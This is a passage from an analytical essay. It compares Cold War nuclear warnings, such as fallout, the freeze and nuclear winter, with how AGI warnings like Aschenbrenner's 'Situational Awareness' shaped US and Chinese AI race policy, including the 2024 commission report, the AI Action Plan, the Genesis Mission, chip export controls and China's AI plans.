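The other explanations still matter. The American missiles in Europe gave Moscow a reason to make a deal, since it could get them removed in return. Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons helps to explain why he accepted a deal that alarmed many conservatives, and the movement had made such a deal popular. But the same movement won no concessions from Yuri Andropov in 1983.

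### The smoke after a nuclear war

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks worked out that the fires of a nuclear war would produce enormous amounts of smoke. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues, known by their initials as TTAPS, then modelled its effects. Soot that rises above the rain that would wash it out absorbs sunlight, leaving the ground below dark and cold. The group estimated that land temperatures could stay below freezing for months, even after some relatively small nuclear wars. Sagan took the warning to the popular press in October 1983, two months before their paper appeared in Science.

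If the nuclear winter predictions were right, a country could destroy itself even with a completely successful attack, because smoke from the enemy's burning cities would ruin its own harvests. The prospect of nuclear winter therefore gave each side a reason not to strike, even if the other side could not hit back. The shared catastrophe in Tan's model of an AGI race gives no such reason, because it drops out of the calculation.

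Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reported that Sagan also called for cutting the world's arsenals to fewer than 1,000 weapons, a level at which he thought nuclear winter very unlikely.

The Reagan administration did not dismiss the science. Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive (2022). But his secretary of defense used it to support the administration's existing policies. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, a report to Congress, Weinberger (1985) argued that if nuclear war might wreck the climate, the country needed stronger deterrence to prevent one. He wrote that the possibility of nuclear winter "adds urgency" to modernisation. Newer, more accurate weapons with smaller explosions would start fewer fires, he argued, and SDI would destroy warheads before they could start any. He also cited nuclear winter against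 the freeze, which would have stopped the United States from replacing its older, dirtier weapons.

The Pentagon used Sagan's warning to argue for more weapons, although he had said nothing about a Soviet lead. The warning probably changed the justification for the weapons programmes more than the programmes themselves, which were all under way before the report. The Pentagon's budget for studying the climate effects was $1.5 million in 1985, while SDI received about $1.4 billion.

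Soviet scientists quickly took up the theory. Weinberger regarded Moscow's interest as propaganda, but an American intelligence study of December 1984 (reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*) acknowledged that nobody knew what Soviet leaders privately believed. *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (Rubinson, 2014) finds that the theory influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons and also resonated in the Soviet Union. *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023) concludes that such consequences have remained "only incidental" to nuclear policy. Both can be true, since people may argue about a theory for years without changing their war plans. Sears therefore seems generous in counting nuclear winter among the full or partial successes. Arsenals shrank greatly after the mid-1980s, but mostly because the Cold War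 ended.

### How the science changed

The first model was crude. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which hold heat and would reduce the cooling. It also spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start. Larger studies later in the 1980s predicted less extreme cold but still found that a major war could be catastrophic for the climate.

Research revived in 2007, when scientists began to model smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. They also found that a war between the United States and Russia could still cool the planet as much as the last ice age had, even with their reduced arsenals. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories have disputed such results. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that institutional interests explain much of this split, because nuclear winter undermines the case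 for a first-strike capability. But these interests have not always decided the findings. In August 1983, an internal study at Livermore, one of these laboratories, estimated that a war with about 6,300 warheads could cool the continents by up to 30°C. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reports that the Livermore scientists found themselves in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS.

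The National Academies report *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) leaves the question open. Its committee found large uncertainties at every step, from how much of a modern city would burn to how high the soot would rise. It also noted that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have. Sagan's warning was reasonable, but he presented it to the public with more certainty than the evidence supported.

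### What these warnings had in common

| | Fallout | Freeze | Nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warned whom | Scientists warned the public and governments | Peace groups warned voters | Scientists warned the public and governments |
| Harm at home | Already present in food and teeth | Only in a future war | Only in a future war, but even for a successful attacker |
| Demand | Stop nuclear tests | Both sides stop testing, producing and deploying | Fewer than 1,000 weapons worldwide |
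| Could rivals check it? | Yes, for atmospheric tests | Partly | Only with inspectors |
| Was the rival willing? | Yes, by 1963 | Yes, after 1985, but to a different deal | Sympathetic in public, unknown in private |
| What the US government did | Moved its tests underground | Launched SDI, later signed the INF Treaty | Paid for research and kept its plans |
| What it would probably have done anyway | Sought some kind of test ban, perhaps later | Much of both | Much the same |

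Warnings about a shared danger do not always lead to restraint. When the atomic scientists campaigned, there was no form of inspection that Moscow would accept and no Soviet leader who wanted a deal. Those two obstacles seem to explain most of the difference between 1946 and 1963. They also help explain why Khrushchev took four years to agree to the atmospheric test ban, and why it took six years for a Soviet leader to accept the INF deal.

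The harm at home, by contrast, mattered because it gave presidents a domestic reward for signing agreements. That reward was strongest for fallout, which was already contaminating milk. People who warn about AGI mostly have to describe a future catastrophe, as Sagan did, and critics can always point to the uncertainties. The limits that people worried about AGI demand are also harder to verify than a ban on atmospheric tests.

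The superpowers also gave up little in 1963. They could stop atmospheric tests because underground tests let them keep developing new weapons. A government under similar pressure over AI might ban the public release of dangerous systems, which would protect its citizens from some harms, but keep building more powerful ones in secret.

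## From "Situational Awareness" to the US AI Action Plan, 2024 to 2025

The nuclear freeze campaigners tried to keep the US-Soviet rivalry out of their message, but Leopold Aschenbrenner made the rivalry with China central to his. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling future superintelligent systems, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. The series of essays ran to 165 pages and about 50,000 words, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Ivanka Trump recommended it on X that September. By the end of 2025 the US government had an AI plan titled "Winning the Race" and a science programme that the White House compared to the Manhattan Project. Most of what the government did has origins older than the essays, even though the sequence of events makes it look as though an AI safety researcher persuaded Washington to race.

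### A warning that combines both messages

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027, based on how quickly models were improving. The computing power that companies used to train their best models was roughly tripling every year, and better algorithms added a similar gain, for a combined improvement of about tenfold a year. Turning chatbots into agents that can carry out whole tasks would add more. Four years of such growth had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student, he wrote, and another jump of that size would produce AGI. Large numbers of AGI systems could then take over AI research, make a decade of progress in a year or less, and build superintelligence.

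Nobody knew how to control systems much smarter than people. Aschenbrenner thought the problem was solvable, but warned that during rapid AI progress "failure could easily be catastrophic".

His warning about China fills a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. He pointed out that in the 1991 Gulf War, a technological lead of twenty or thirty years allowed an American-led coalition to destroy the Iraqi army in a hundred hours of ground fighting, with 292 coalition deaths. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive, and might even allow a country to find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. He thought China was behind, but that it could build power stations faster than the United States and steal the key algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories.

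Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of AGI was one more reason for the United States to get far ahead. A country with a two-year lead could give up six months of it to check whether its systems were safe, which a country only two months ahead could not do. He expected that once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits.

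Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, he described leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily, Congress providing trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He argued that no start-up could keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should have sole command of such a weapon. He insisted that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", but he also recommended the project. He wrote that if it was inevitable, "earlier seems better", and in *V. Parting Thoughts* he dismissed calls for an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way". The response *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* grants that rapid scaling could produce AGI and that AGI would matter to military competition, but disputes that a government takeover has to follow.

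### Whether the essay helps to create the race

Gideon Futerman, who studies existential risks, replied within weeks that the essay was dangerous as well as mistaken. He started from Sears's finding that warnings on behalf of humanity tend to fail when a story about protecting the nation becomes dominant. By his count, Aschenbrenner used the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the risk that AGI poses to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China.

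Futerman mainly argued that Aschenbrenner's description could make itself true. Once officials believe that national survival depends on having AGI first, they will race even if nobody is racing against them. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on fear to make the government race, but it also requires the government to stop later and spend its lead on safety. Officials who see AI as a contest for survival are unlikely to do that, because they will not feel that they have time to spare. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany dropped out, and the United States kept building missiles after it had learned that there was no missile gap.

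The word counts are weaker evidence than this argument. Thirty-one mentions in 50,000 words is about one every 1,600 words, and Futerman counted "humanity" when Aschenbrenner often wrote "mankind" or "self-destruction" instead. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells came to a similar view by a different method. They found that most of the technical and scientific texts they studied treat humanity as the thing to protect, and they single out Aschenbrenner's essay as an exception, in which China threatens a "free world" led by the United States.

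Aschenbrenner's defenders answer that Futerman treats the race as a result of the stories people tell, when it is a result of incentives. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, governments will want it whatever anyone writes. They add that Aschenbrenner values American leadership as a way to protect everyone's future. Futerman replies that a race would be just as dangerous if it were begun for humanity's sake rather than America's.

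Aschenbrenner called an international safety treaty "fanciful" because officials in Washington and Beijing who believed in AGI strongly enough to fear it would also understand the danger of being months behind. Each side would be tempted to break the treaty in secret and would suspect the other of doing so. His argument implies that a warning that makes governments fear AGI will also make them fear falling behind, which is a problem for everyone who warns about AGI, including those who never mention China.

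Futerman conceded that the best objection to his view was that a treaty would be unstable, but he thought people drew too much from it. Governments can impose testing rules and security standards through ordinary politics, without a treaty. He also suggested that AGI might cost so much that only a frightened government would pay for it, in which case less alarm would mean more time. That suggestion has not held up well, since American companies went on to spend hundreds of billions of dollars of their own and their investors' money on data centres. This private spending also counts against Aschenbrenner's forecast, since by the end of 2025 the laboratories had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions.

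The argument from incentives depends on what officials believe. Few of them would work out for themselves that a country with a two-year lead in AI could defeat a nuclear power, just as few Americans in 1940 could have worked out how much uranium a bomb needed. An essay can spread such a belief, so it matters whether the officials who called for a race got it from Aschenbrenner.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

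The most promising place to look for evidence is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member panel that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. On 19 November 2024, its members voted unanimously to submit their *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ...".

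Under the recommendation, Congress would authorise and fund multi-year government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, so suppliers would have to fill those orders before others. The recommendation contains no safety conditions. It defines AGI both as AI "as good as or better than" people and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A programme could meet the first, lower standard years before the second.

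Jacob Helberg, a member of the Commission who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The Commission's full report, nearly 800 pages long, offers no evidence for this claim. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the proposed American programme.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, did not think he needed such evidence. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he recalled telling his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he said in May 2025 that he assumed China's best work was "behind the curtain", and that Americans "should assume that at all times". Analysts of the missile gap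 had reasoned in much the same way. This assumption is a sensible precaution against surprise, but under it, no evidence short of complete knowledge of Chinese laboratories could justify slowing down.

Axios also asked Kuiken about the fear that people could lose control of AGI. He said there were "definitely risks along the way", but that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese.

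Aschenbrenner's essay appeared in June 2024, early enough to have had some influence on the Commission's report, which covers events up to 11 October. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of the security needed for a government programme, credits him with bringing the idea of an AGI Manhattan Project into the mainstream. Some people who worry about AI risk blamed their own community. In the discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one wrote that "we contributed to this" and that many important people had read Aschenbrenner.

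None of this shows that Kuiken had read him, or that reading him changed what Kuiken proposed. The idea was also much older than the essay. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation of company lobbying, cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". In any case, Congress did not create the programme the Commission wanted.

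### DeepSeek and a change of government

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1. It came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests, and DeepSeek appeared to have spent far less on training than its American competitors. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

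Like Sputnik, R1 was an event Americans noticed without another American having to describe it. It made the rival message much more believable. It also arrived just as a new government was replacing its predecessor's policies, so it is easy to credit R1 with decisions Trump's team had already made.

The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, a week before the markets crashed in reaction to the model. On 23 January, still before the crash, he ordered his staff to write an AI action plan and made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, cited R1 as evidence that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would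 do the same".

The new administration also rejected the message that AI was dangerous. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Vance and his colleagues had heard the warnings about AGI but regarded them as an excuse for regulation.

R1 affected export controls less consistently than one would expect if fear of China were driving policy. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, told Axios that the news was "really quite helpful" as the government considered tightening the controls. In April the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. It reversed that decision in July, and in December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make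 its own. So officials who agreed that China was close behind could reach opposite conclusions about what to sell it.

### Deterrence in place of a sprint

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which uses the language of national security to argue against an AGI Manhattan Project. They were an unlikely group of critics. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired a national commission that urged the United States to compete harder with China in AI. Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI companies and the Pentagon. Six weeks earlier, he had bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

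They objected that a project to build superintelligence would be too large to hide, and that China, expecting it to end in American domination or in an AI that nobody could control, would try to stop it. China might begin with spying, then corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, damage a power plant, or even bomb a data centre. The United States could do the same to China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They thought that it already existed in rough form and that governments should make it more stable, for example by spelling out which actions would provoke sabotage and by building data centres far from cities.

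In Tan's model of the race, sabotage hurts only the Leader, so this threat, unlike a warning about catastrophe, could deter a government that neither trusts its rival nor cares about humanity. In the earlier example, a state would try to lead once the prize was worth more than 12.5. If leading also brought an expected loss of 20 from sabotage, that threshold would rise to 37.5.

The weak point of MAIM is knowing when to act. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to judge when a rival's training run has turned from ordinary business into a bid for domination. A government that fears it will notice too late has a reason to strike early, and one that fears sabotage has a reason to bury its data centres and hide its progress, which would alarm its rival further. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe an attack on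 another country's data centres as the extreme result of treating AI as a national security matter, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count on the threat of such attacks to keep the peace.

They also recommended keeping advanced chips and stolen models away from terrorists and hostile states, and building more chips in the United States. Building more chips is a race measure, though milder than a crash programme. Their proposals show that people can use security language to argue against such a programme, but the Trump administration did not adopt their central idea.

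### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its first sentence says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and power supplies, discouraging strict state laws, and increasing the use of AI in federal agencies, above all the Defense Department.

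This was a different race from Aschenbrenner's. The plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and some officials responsible for AI policy did not expect either soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, victory meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", with other countries buying American chips and models. A race for customers has no end point or decisive moment, so it is less likely to lead to a pre-emptive strike, but it still gives officials a reason to treat safety rules as a handicap.

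The plan also contains safety measures. It calls for research into how AI models work internally and how to control them, tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to run many of the tests. The Biden administration had set up this office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's officials renamed it in June 2025.

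On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The Commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI a year earlier, but the order set no goal of building AGI, merged no companies and provided no new money, since a president cannot appropriate funds.

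The department had proposed a similar initiative in 2024, under Biden, called FASST, to build AI for science and security from the same laboratories, computers and data. The laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, so people there would have thought of the comparison without Aschenbrenner. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" in April 2025.

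### Who told the race story

American companies were citing competition with China to argue against restrictions and for more defence spending years before most politicians had heard of AGI. Transformer traces the story to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts.

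The AI laboratories changed their message later, according to Grace Werner, a writer with a background in international relations. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024), she observed that they used to promise benefits for all of humanity and discuss the risks of their own models. Over about two years, they began to describe AI as a contest between nations, in which the main danger was that China would get powerful systems first. In a 2024 Washington Post article, Altman asked for huge investments in infrastructure and used "us" in a way that, in Werner's reading, merged OpenAI with the United States.

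Werner suggests several motives. A company that appears essential to national security may escape unwelcome rules, gain an advantage over domestic competitors and win public money. Hostility to China was also almost the only cause that could get Republicans and Democrats to spend money together. But she does not think the executives were merely cynical, because the early writings of Altman and Amodei convinced her that they believed AI was a winner-takes-all game. Altman's 2017 pitch to intelligence officials fits both self-interest and sincere belief, and suggests that the main change after 2022 was in what the laboratories said in public.

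The clearest evidence of lobbying is in what companies requested. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and, according to Transformer, invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI cited beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, have the government use more AI, and let companies train models on copyrighted work. The finished plan supports the first two but does not mention copyright. Companies got much of what they wanted, but the administration disliked regulation and included many former technology investors, so it might have done the same without being asked.

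In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The campaign warned on its website that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people used them. He may have had other reasons, but the industry had also lobbied him with several arguments besides the race with China. The sponsors got the outcome they wanted, with no sign that the race message caused it.

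The companies also disagreed. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports so that the United States would win, while Nvidia said the country would win by "sharing our technologies with the world". Each position suited the company that held it. The idea of a race could be used to argue for opposing policies, and the choice between them depended on which companies and advisers had access to the government at the time.

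Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), paid for some of the policy research the investigation describes. This makes the investigation's criticism of people worried about AGI somewhat more credible, since the criticism falls partly on Transformer's own funder.

### What the coding study adds

Official documents can be used to check whether the government learned its language from the companies or the researchers. In the 25 American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded, "security" appeared 1,367 times and "risk" 1,135 times, compared with 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary". They took their first codes from securitisation theory and added others after a first reading.

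Government bodies differed greatly from one another. The table gives the share of all coded passages in three documents.

| Document | "Militarization" | "Regulation" | "Adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | 10.67% | 3.34% | 5.5% |
| Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, 2020 | 43.7% | not given | 6.21% |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | 1.60% | 20.32% | not given |

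The two documents with the most military language are the oldest, and the first contains 696 references to China. They appeared before ChatGPT and the public statements about extinction, and four or five years before Aschenbrenner's essay. Biden's order, which has the least military language, came five months after the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement. If warnings about AGI generally pushed officials towards the language of threats, the later documents should have used more of it than the earlier ones.

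Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells asked whether party explained the difference, since most of the threatening texts date from Trump's first term. They left the question open because Trump also signed an order in 2020 that reads more like risk management. Their finding that language depends on the type of government body seems to explain more. A national security commission will look for enemies, while a White House order instructing a dozen civilian agencies will consist mostly of rules. But there are only a few documents of each kind, so one unusual text could change the pattern. Counting words in official documents also cannot show what officials said in private.

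### Researchers, companies or officials

The strongest case against people worried about AGI rests on the Biden administration's export controls. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. WIRED, whose reporting Transformer cites, traced key work on these controls to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT's release, three ideas from the same circles spread through the administration: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. People who feared AGI thus helped design race measures from inside the government, where they didn't need to warn the public.

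Even the chip controls had motives besides fear of AGI. The National Security Commission on AI had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021 for military and economic reasons, and the first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Without any AGI researchers, American officials would probably still have limited China's access to some chips, but perhaps later and with less attention to the chips that AI companies need.

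| Measure | Link to warnings about AGI | What would probably have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | People worried about advanced AI helped to design them | Some controls, perhaps narrower or later |
| Call for an AGI Manhattan Project, November 2024 | The essay came five months earlier, but nobody has shown that the Commission relied on it | A tough proposal on Chinese technology, perhaps without AGI |
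| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | None in favour of repeal; the order was itself partly a response to warnings | The same, since Trump's party had promised it |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Little, since key officials did not expect AGI soon | Much the same |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | A shared comparison with the Manhattan Project | A similar programme, perhaps under another name |

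Company lobbying explains more of the detail in the Action Plan, such as its attention to permits, electricity and state laws. It explains export controls less well, since they cost Nvidia a lot of money, and it cannot explain why a story about China was so persuasive. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the research organisation New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything could get it done. Companies took advantage of that attitude but had not created it. The review commission was set up in 2000 to study the Chinese threat, and would have recommended some kind of competition with China in any year.

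Existing rivalry therefore seems to explain the general direction of American policy, and lobbying much of its content. Aschenbrenner and others who feared AGI played a smaller part. They helped make chips the main target of controls, and they made a government AGI project respectable enough for a commission to propose, though not for Congress to fund. This contributed to the race, but it came almost entirely from people who warned both that AGI was dangerous and that a rival might build it first. There is little sign that warnings about the danger alone made any American official want to go faster.

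### Evidence that would connect a warning to a decision

The record of 2024 and 2025 consists mostly of public statements, in which officials give the reasons they want others to hear. Historians of the atomic bomb have much better evidence, which lets them trace Conant's change of mind about the bomb to the British findings. Comparable evidence for AGI would show that an official who had opposed a crash programme supported one after encountering a particular warning.

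Successive drafts of the Commission's recommendations would be the most useful documents for judging whether Aschenbrenner's essay influenced them. If AGI first appeared in a draft written after June 2024, alongside his arguments or phrases, his influence would be hard to deny. The essay could not have been the source if Kuiken had already proposed the programme in 2023. Kuiken could also resolve much of the question by saying what he had read.

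The Action Plan is easier to study because the government published the roughly 10,000 comments it received. A researcher could check which proposals appear in the plan but not in Trump's earlier promises, and see who had asked for them. Company proposals that the administration rejected are just as important, since a study of only the successful ones would overstate lobbyists' influence. Meeting records could show whether officials had seen a comment before they wrote the matching passage.

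Comparing officials who received different warnings would also help. If members of Congress who had heard only about loss of control later voted for more testing, while similar members who had also heard about China voted for more subsidies, that would be good evidence that the warning about China mattered. But members choose whom to meet, and those already worried about China are more likely to invite someone who will talk about it.

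## How China's government heard the race story, 2016 to 2026

Chinese officials read what Washington publishes about AI. Gregory Allen, an American analyst, travelled to China four times in 2018 to meet officials, military researchers and executives. He wrote in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) that government bodies there routinely translated and circulated American official and think-tank reports. A warning to Congress about an AGI race therefore also reaches Chinese officials, who may respond by joining the race. But the American signals that first alarmed Chinese strategists were a board game, a military strategy and two research reports, none of which was a warning about an AGI race.

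### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, an ancient Chinese game that was much harder for computers than chess. De Seta writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the livestreams. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's best player. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. China was to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, with a core AI industry output of 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

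Many accounts call AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", but much of the evidence comes from two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. They told The New York Times in 2017 that the Go defeats had influenced the plan. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) and Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* both rely on that report, so they do not confirm it independently. Kai-Fu Lee, who invests in Chinese AI companies, also described an overnight AI "fever", though he thought it "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik".

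Military writers left a fuller record. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng collected 140 Chinese articles for *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, all published between 1988 and 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Such articles were rare until 2015. Authors then began to discuss AlphaGo and the "Third Offset", a strategy the US defense secretary had announced in late 2014. Chinese writers saw it as a plan to use AI to stay ahead. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and together they name it more often than all other countries combined.

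The most cited article, from 2016, is about AlphaGo's military potential. A co-author, Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, wrote elsewhere that a country that fell behind in this technology might never catch up, "because war may not give you time". Aschenbrenner made a similar argument to Americans eight years later.

Chinese strategists also studied two White House reports on AI from 2016 and took them as a sign that Washington was about to make AI a national strategy. Foreign analysts later found close similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan, even in policy details.

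The articles Zeng collected show that people close to the armed forces saw AlphaGo as a military matter, but they are weaker evidence of what the State Council thought. Zeng selected them by title, which favours enthusiasts, and none is an official statement. Many also appeared after the State Council issued its AI plan in July 2017, too late to have shaped it.

### What was already under way

Ding argues that the plan mostly formalised existing efforts, and lists several of them.

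| When | What Chinese authorities did |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Launched "Internet Plus", a policy to make China a digital power |
| April 2016 | Set a target of making 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020 |
| 2016 | Issued a three-year plan for an AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan |
| 2016 | Ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks in a plan for strategic industries |
| February 2017 | Made "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" a national megaproject, which brings substantial funding |
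| June 2017 | Announced a $5 billion AI fund in the city of Tianjin |

Only the first of these came before AlphaGo's victory over Lee, so the list is weaker evidence against the Sputnik story than it looks. But the robot plan followed the match by only a month, so ministries had probably begun drafting it before then. China's technology giants had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

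Bureaucratic interests shaped the plan too. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), by Rogier Creemers, Paul Triolo and colleagues, Creemers calls the plan "not a moonshot" and compares it to a Santa's list, with some phrases added only to soothe rival departments. Triolo and Graham Webster see the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had been losing influence, as the main force behind the plan. China would probably have adopted a national AI plan within a few years without AlphaGo, but the matches seem to have made it more urgent.

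### A government that warns its own officials

In the American cases, people usually warned the government, or one part of the government warned another. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) describes how China's central government issues the warning itself, presenting AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. It can draw on anxieties about technological weakness that date from China's defeats by better-armed foreign powers in the nineteenth century. Rivalry with other great powers and the Communist Party's concern for its own survival also encourage this language.

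Zeng thinks the underlying aim is mainly economic, because the party's legitimacy depends heavily on growth. In an interview, *Can China become the AI superpower?* (Horton and Zeng, 2021), Zeng described the 2017 plan as primarily a way to get domestic actors to innovate. More than 20 cities then adopted their own AI policies, with tax cuts and other incentives for companies.

A slogan about leading the world may therefore have been meant for mayors deciding what to subsidise. Zeng says that China's open ambition also alarmed its foreign competitors. Transformer traced the American story of an AI race with China to this same plan, and that story then became an argument in Washington for restricting China. Zeng also warned that security language could hurt China's AI industry by turning it inwards.

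### The chip controls

China's clearest response to American fears concerns computer chips. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, and in 2014 it set out to lead in every major segment by 2030. According to *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025), the government aimed to meet 70 per cent of the country's chip needs by 2025, but in 2024 it was meeting only an estimated 30 per cent.

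Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that two rounds of American controls had "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". The first, under Trump, cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The second was the Biden administration's chip controls of 2022 and 2023. Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent of the AI chips sold there.

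Chan calls the Chinese chip effort "Manhattan Project-like", almost the phrase that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used for its proposed AGI programme. People worried about advanced AI helped design the 2022 controls, so the chip effort is the most direct known case of their fears leading to a Chinese race measure. The controls also did some of what their designers wanted, because Chinese laboratories still struggle to get enough computing power. Chan expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

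Bartley thinks the export bans also led Beijing to take control of AI policy away from local governments. The timing only partly supports this. Two documents he cites as signs of the change date from July 2021 and August 2022, before Biden's first chip controls, so at most they were responses to the earlier measures. Beijing also had domestic reasons. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly criticised local officials for reckless investment in strategic industries.

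### What Beijing wants from AI

"The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI," Chan told the committee. They want to use AI throughout the economy and public services, including in factories, hospitals, schools and laboratories. The government's recent "AI Plus" initiative is meant to achieve this. The armed forces and security services want AI for their own purposes.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes these priorities partly to policy and partly to constraints on the industry. In the testimony, Chan described three contests besides the one over chips:

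- **Efficiency.** Chinese laboratories try to get more from limited computing power, for example with models that use only some of their parts for each piece of text.
- **Adoption.** Many companies let anyone download their models free of charge. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.
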